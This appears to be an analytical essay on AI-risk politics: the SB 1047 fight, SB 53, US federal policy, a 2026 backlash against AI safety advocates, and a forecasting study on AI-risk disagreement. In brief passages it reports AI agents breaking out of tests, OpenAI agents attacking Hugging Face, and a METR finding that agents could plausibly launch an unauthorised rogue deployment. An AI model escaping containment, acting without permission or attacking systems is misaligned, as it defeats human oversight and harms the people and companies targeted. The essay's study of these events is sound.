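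"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by an AI acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were similarly severe. The attorney general could seek fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that had cost $100 million to train, the maximum fines would be at least $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation had done harm or created an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for that condition, which significantly weakened the bill, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

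### Would developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at that stage required companies to certify their assessment of a model's risks under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison, as the trade group Chamber of Progress pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. But a statement is perjury only if the person making it knows it is false. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that a wrong prediction made in good faith is not perjury, and Brookings agreed.

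The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more careful. It warned on its website that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could send a developer to jail, which is much closer to what the bill said. In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that company officers would have to guess which risks to list and how large they were, and might fear prosecution for leaving one out. It is reasonable to object to swearing to a forecast. Later that month, lawmakers replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability for false statements, so the jail claim had no basis in the bill that reached Newsom.

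The firm also said that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings counts this as a misrepresentation, but the clause the firm quoted set no minimum cost. It applied only to fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10²⁶ cost $100 million. No small start-up could afford that in 2024, but computing gets cheaper over time. The final bill included the $10 million minimum.

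Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Lawmakers had already limited part of the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer", but another part still referred to any covered model until they fixed it in August. Brookings therefore considers it unclear whether Li misrepresented the bill.

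A false claim by critics probably weakened the bill in one place. They said developers would have to prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Lawmakers changed the standard to "reasonable care", which Brookings considers legally clearer but probably less demanding.

### Sponsors and investors

Other opponents attacked the people behind the bill. Fortune described the two sides as "doomers" and "accelerationists", and quoted Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, as saying "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism. A critic quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* blamed "a handful of delusional think tanks". The industry group NetChoice did address the evidence. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms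 "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law meant to prevent the first catastrophe has to be passed before one happens.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's outside sponsors. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* said the center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm, said that the group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

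In July Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and had just launched publicly. The bill would make developers pay for audits. Hendrycks answered that Gray Swan did not plan to sell those audits, but Pirate Wires replied that developers might still buy the company's tools to meet the bill's other requirements. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

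This was a fair question to ask of someone testifying for the bill, and supporters asked similar questions about its opponents. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, and The American Prospect reported that her household had between $16 million and $80 million invested in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The magazine also calculated that three Silicon Valley members of Congress who opposed the bill had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software companies, including donations by employees.

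Financial interests don't explain the whole dispute. Elon Musk endorsed the bill although he owned an AI company, and Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, opposed it in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) because it might harm open-source developers. After the veto, Aguirre wrote for the Future of Life Institute, in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024), that the only reasonable interpretation of the lobbying was that the companies wanted to be "accountable to no one". This is asymmetric explanation, since lawmakers had found some of the objections good enough to amend the bill.

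### Four polls and two answers

Both sides said that the public agreed with them. In May, a poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety found 77% support. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce publicised one that found 28% support (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran several, including its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After complaints about the wording, it wrote another with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

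| Poll | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophes if developers took too few precautions; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency, fines for "small startup companies", and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits and a new state board; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

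Rosenblatt's poll question was misleading. The bill allowed fines in the tens of millions of dollars, but only for a company that had spent enormous sums on a model, and not simply for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". The question also gave no argument for the bill, and just before it, respondents read that AI might create up to 11 million jobs in California. Wiener said the pollster had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

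The September poll is the best of these because a supporter and an opponent of the bill agreed on the wording. In the first question, supporters led opponents by 37 points. When respondents read the names of prominent supporters and opponents together with some of their arguments, the lead fell to 15 points, 48% to 33%. The names may have contributed to the drop, but the poll can't separate their effect from that of the arguments.

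### Why did Newsom veto it?

The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder, so the campaign may have persuaded a few senators.

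Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

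In his veto message, Newsom did not mention doomers, jail or Hendrycks. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he contrasted the bill with others he had signed on "specific, known risks". Representative Zoe Lofgren had made a similar contrast in an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, calling the bill "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks. Newsom may have taken the point from such critics, but it was a common one.

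Newsom's objection that the bill covered only large models is hard to accept as the main reason for his veto. Opponents had demanded that small developers be exempt, and a bill that covered small models too would have angered them more. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but that law requires much less of developers, so he may have cared less about the threshold. His objection about risky uses is more consistent, though rules about uses wouldn't stop a terrorist from designing a weapon with a general-purpose model.

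Lobbyists had access to Newsom. According to The American Prospect, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had attended during the pandemic, and Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with close ties to him. These ties make influence plausible, but they don't show whether he changed his mind, or why. KQED reports that he was already noncommittal in May, before Y Combinator's letter and the Gray Swan affair. He also had an obvious economic reason for caution, since California is home, according to his veto message, to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

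Party leaders made a veto politically easier for Newsom. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for one on 15 August, and Pelosi opposed the bill the next day. According to *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign against the bill, Pelosi cited Li and the members' letter, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. Someone who counted these statements as independent judgements would have overestimated the case against the bill.

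The misleading claims contributed to the amendments and probably to the opposition among Democrats. There is no good evidence that the attacks on Hendrycks or effective altruism decided the veto. Lobbying, pressure from party leaders and Newsom's own doubts could have led him to veto the bill without those attacks.

### Two meanings of "safety"

The bill's supporters might have had a stronger coalition if more AI ethics researchers had joined them. The two camps did not come together, even though they used a word in common. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for something that groups can share while understanding it differently. They studied a zoology museum where several groups used the same specimens and maps for their own purposes.

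*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) applies the idea to the term "AI safety". In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the safety principle included protection from discrimination in ordinary use. In SB 1047, safety meant preventing disasters. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI could include both, because it listed civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under one broad title. SB 1047 had to define the harms for which a company could be sued, and discrimination by a hiring program was not one of them.

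Alex Hanna, head of research at Timnit Gebru's institute, told KQED that the bill reflected too much concern with existential risk. Hanna wanted lawmakers to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. But Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for a separate bill against AI discrimination, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

The other bill, AB 2930, failed after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment and its author withdrew it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied against it, as had nearly 100 companies from other industries. This points more to business opposition than to SB 1047 as the reason it failed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed both bills, so the two camps shared some opponents even when they disagreed with each other about safety.

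A shared wish to restrain large companies did more to create alliances than the word "safety" did. Economic Security California, a progressive group, co-sponsored SB 1047, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. After the veto, Ball's *What Comes After SB 1047?* warned risk researchers against joining unions and "tech 'ethics' activists" in a wider campaign. Ball thus drew a new boundary, treating risk researchers as respectable if they stayed away from those groups.

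### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including Li, to advise on the most advanced models. Wiener followed the group's report with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The new law kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophic risk, as well as its published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It dropped the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 wrote companies' voluntary commitments into law. Brookings also notes that much of it codifies what large companies already claimed to do.

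The attacks on motives continued after the veto. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, and opponents of state AI laws wanted the federal government to override them.

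## How did attacks on AI doomers affect national policy?

Opponents of state AI laws asked the federal government to override those laws. The administration had already dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, though governments had been eager to use the word two years earlier.

### From Bletchley to Paris

AI risk researchers had their first big success with governments in November 2023, only five months after Yoshua Bengio and others signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report on the risks.

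Before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaign groups wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event a "missed opportunity" that left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, suggested in a London speech that when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him. The summit's declaration mentioned bias and privacy, but the complaint about the programme was fair, since most of the roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophes.

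Later hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's title. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to ask whether a safety rule requested by a large company would benefit the public or the company. That is a sensible question about any rule, and AI ethics researchers had been asking it too. But the term "hand-wringing" only describes the people who worry and is not a reason to think they are wrong.

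The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's closing statement. Britain thought the statement included too little about national security and how countries should govern AI together, which was nearly the opposite of Vance's explanation.

### New names for the institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on alignment, the problem that worries AI risk researchers most, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

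The American institute changed more. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted research partners to have. In the same new cooperative agreement, the agency asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. The center was still to study whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons.

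The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Paul Christiano, the risk researcher whose appointment in 2024 had been a sign of the camp's influence, apparently stayed longer. *A guide to the AI tribes*, an undated newsletter post, lists him as CAISI's current head of safety.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, which risk researchers had wanted for years, but it also told the standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. This disappointed AI ethics researchers who had hoped that governments would turn to present harms once they heard less about extinction.

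Attacks on "doomers" probably played only a small part in these changes. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Lutnick's complaint about censorship was in the same spirit. Biden's officials had used "safety" to cover both civil rights and biological weapons, so successors who disliked the focus on civil rights had a reason to drop the term, even though they still wanted protection from biological weapons.

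### Sacks, Anthropic and the subpoenas

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about why he found AI frightening as well as promising. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

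Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which put its heaviest duties on large developers. This was a good reply to the charge of harming start-ups, but it doesn't show that the law burdened Anthropic, which already did much of what it required. Sacks could have made that narrower argument with some justification. Neither that argument nor the charge about start-ups would have answered Clark's essay, which was about what AI systems were becoming able to do.

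OpenAI had meanwhile used the courts to seek information about its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the non-profits that also objected. It subpoenaed documents from several of them. One was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53 and filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. In October 2025 Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner in August with a subpoena for documents, including his private messages to California legislators.

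The Midas Project, an AI company watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, also received a subpoena. Johnston told NBC News that the subpoena had made it practically impossible for the group to get insurance.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a way to find out who was funding the company's opponents. A company may reasonably ask whether the man suing it pays the people who support his case. Private messages about a state bill are much harder to connect to that question. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which became law the month after Calvin received his. But they may have discouraged people from speaking. Zeff reported that many non-profit leaders would talk only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

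### Coxon's resignation

Alarm about AI was already growing in September 2026 because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests that summer. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action.

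The researcher Parker Thayer called Coxon's posts the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. He had found that well-known "doomers" spread the posts in the first few minutes. He said these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies, and that two of the main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. He also found it suspicious that Coxon had spoken out so close to the release of Sanders's bill. Musk replied that someone had long been preparing the groundwork for "this psy op".

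Thayer's findings are also consistent with Coxon acting alone. People who fear AI follow each other online, so they would be among the first to repeat such a warning. A senator who already wanted to restrict AI would naturally announce a bill while the public was paying attention. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and having a researcher resign and call the company reckless would be an odd form of publicity.

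On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman agreed and wrote that competition did not "justify recklessness". Musk also called for more government oversight, days after his remark about a psy op. He evidently thought a campaign could be orchestrated and still be about a real danger.

### The hoax

President Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea that AI might take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump put the warnings in the same class as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

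Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, since a company that wants regulatory capture expects to profit from the rules. In the same posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Earlier in 2026, his administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. So he was willing to restrain an AI company while denying that AI needed other restraints.

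Other officials attacked effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Two days after Trump's posts, an account linked to the department posted a picture of him with a raised fist and wrote in the caption that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*).

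The following week a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to its members' interest in animal welfare. He or she also named Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement's network. Amodei denies being a member, and Anthropic's leaders had been distancing themselves from the movement since at least 2025.

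Officials could fairly point out that effective altruists had funded much of the research and that Amodei had personal ties to the movement. But the July attack on Hugging Face was just as alarming whatever effective altruists believed about shrimp welfare. The criticism of effective altruism also left out Altman, who had given a warning similar to Amodei's.

Some people who wanted regulation also ridiculed AI doomers. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagined a government that ignored aviation engineers and paid bloggers to study the risk of superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and attacking people with drones. Greenwood used the analogy to argue that specialists in present harms deserve more money and influence. He also assumed that the danger doomers warned about was imaginary, which was a weaker assumption after AI agents had attacked a real company.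 A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy".

### Ten thousand posts

Johnston, whose group OpenAI had subpoenaed, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He published his results on 25 September in Model Republic, an online newsletter. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine predated September, but posts about each rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

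Johnston concluded that the attacks came largely from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. He named Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, two other advocacy groups that oppose regulation, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also found frequent critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who thought the warnings were hype.

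Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the backlash, so his method can't show how much of it came from the industry. Suppose 1,000 accounts attack AI safety. Fifty belong to people with industry ties, who write 20 posts each, and the other 950 write one post each. The industry accounts write 1,000 of the 1,950 posts, or about half, but a researcher who studied only the 50 busiest accounts would attribute every post collected to the industry. Johnston's selection was less extreme, since he included several critics without industry ties, but he didn't compare his accounts with a random sample of critics.

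A sudden rise in posts isn't good evidence of coordination either. Coxon and Amodei had just made AI safety the biggest technology story in the country, so people who dislike AI safety would have posted more about it even without coordinating. Shared instructions, payments or copied wording would be better evidence. Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) had come closer to that in January, reporting that more than a dozen conservative influencers had written suspiciously similar posts against a bill on chip exports to China.

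One of the nine lines of attack, that existing liability law makes new AI rules unnecessary, was an ordinary policy argument. Counting it with insults like "doomer cult" makes the campaign of abuse look larger than it was.

Johnston is open about which side he favours, and he acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and deserve scrutiny too. But he made much the same inference as Thayer. Each found people with common interests and overlapping funders posting about the same subject at the same time, and each took this as a sign of a campaign by the other side.

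Independent reporters confirm the government's part in the backlash. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy, and Curi and Caputo's memo shows that a political adviser was supplying material. Basu reports that Sacks and his co-hosts suggested on their podcast that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. None of these reports shows that AI companies directed the officials or paid for their posts. Officials and investors who disliked regulation could have repeated each other's arguments without being told to.

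The campaign also began before Coxon's resignation. By June 2026, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* had accused Humans First, a group that recruits conservatives to support AI safeguards, of being a front for the effective altruist left. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two well-known figures on the American right, had signed the group's founding document. The Dossier treated their signatures as camouflage, though the two men may simply have agreed with the document.

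### Guardrails after the hoax

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced that he and the heads of leading AI companies had signed an accord. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the companies' technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Risk researchers had long asked for outside reviews, but the accord is voluntary, so companies may be free to ignore the reviewers' findings.

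On 4 October Trump created an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members including Michael, who had just called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies. AI risk researchers might therefore get to present their proposals, though to people who had attacked or invested against them.

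Talks with China went further in acknowledging the danger. After a summit in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control", which is close to what the risk researchers want.

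Trump's public statements on AI regulation varied. In an interview reported in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, provided the United States did not fall far behind China. Ten days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

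These statements are compatible if Trump wants companies to take precautions he approves of but doesn't want Congress to impose any. But by November he was describing AI's dangers as something to manage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were a hoax. The September attacks did not stop him from acknowledging the danger or discussing it with China.

### The Senate

In mid-September senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the bipartisan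 talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

The attacks may have contributed to the lack of consensus in Congress by making it politically riskier for Republicans to agree with people their president had called conspirators. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) connects that lack of consensus with Trump's opposition to regulation. But he had opposed it long before Coxon resigned. He revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and that December ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress also had very little time. With one week left before the Senate's election break, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass was a weak one on electricity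 costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The proposal to override state laws was another obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Some of the opposition came from conservatives who were not much concerned about AI causing human extinction. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the ban would have undone a law her state had just passed to protect children. Calling AI safety "woke" could divide these conservatives from people who worry about extinction, but it gives Paxton no reason to want the Texas law repealed.

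Republican and Democratic voters also had similar views on AI. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a poll by the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute in which 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted guardrails on AI. In a less partisan 2025 poll by the Pew Research Center, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

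Public concern about AI seems to have grown during the September campaign. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that found AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the previous year. Respondents had also heard about Coxon, Altman's warning and the hacked companies, so neither result shows that the attacks backfired. Concern might have grown even faster without them.

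## What gets the two sides to argue about evidence?

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent eight weeks debating it with moderators. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers had also run Karger's 2022 tournament, organized the debate as an adversarial collaboration. In that format, opponents must show they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that the two groups understood each other well but remained very far apart.

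### Eleven against eleven

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on particular risks. All 11 had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

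The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent where the two summarised each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became combative.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded after GPT-4 came out, not to anything a sceptic had told them.

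Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group had put them. One sceptic, writing on the concerned group's behalf, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Most participants were satisfied with their opponents. So these 22 people kept disagreeing without insulting each other, though the organisers had picked people likely to cooperate.

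### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions that events would answer by 2030 and that might change someone's estimate of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how high they would put the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers then worked out whether learning the answer should narrow or widen the disagreement within each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

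| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of "yes", concerned | Chance of "yes", sceptical | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | Narrows by 5.4% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | Narrows by 1.4% |
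| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Widens by 1.6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | Widens by 2.0% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | Widens by 5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | Widens by 10.3% |

(The chances are group medians. The last column is for the median pair, on a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

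The METR question was the best of these, but the forecasts of one pair, "Blake" and "Yael" (both aliases), show how little it could do.

- Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, so they started 22.7 points apart.
- If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, which would leave them 30.3 points apart. If METR did not, Yael would come down to 19.4%, and the gap would be 19.2 points.
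- Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The study's method of combining their odds gives about 22%.
- The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points, about one point less than at the start.

A "yes" would widen the disagreement between these two. Answering the question narrows it on average only because "no" is the more likely answer and would reassure Yael.

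The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk from seeing how some popular talking points were resolved, such as whether American growth averages 4% a year or whether the government requires tests before AI systems are deployed.

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be much less worried if alignment researchers were too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic wrote. The sceptics would take more notice if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5% or more.

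### Why views barely moved

Part of the explanation is that a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Events before 2030 may also reveal little about a catastrophe that could come as late as 2100.

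The groups also started from different views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither side could easily check the other's view by experiment.

Both sides agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected slow adoption, weak robots and many jobs that still needed people. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

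The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They agree less than it appears, because the list of bad outcomes included a severe fall in well-being as well as extinction. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the sceptics gave 7.6%, a difference that matters a good deal to a legislator deciding what to do this year.

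Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The first report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's subtitle refers only to its "limits".

### What has happened since

The METR question is still open. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after that assessment. The attack makes a "yes" by 2030 more plausible, although it does not show that agents could survive a shutdown attempt.

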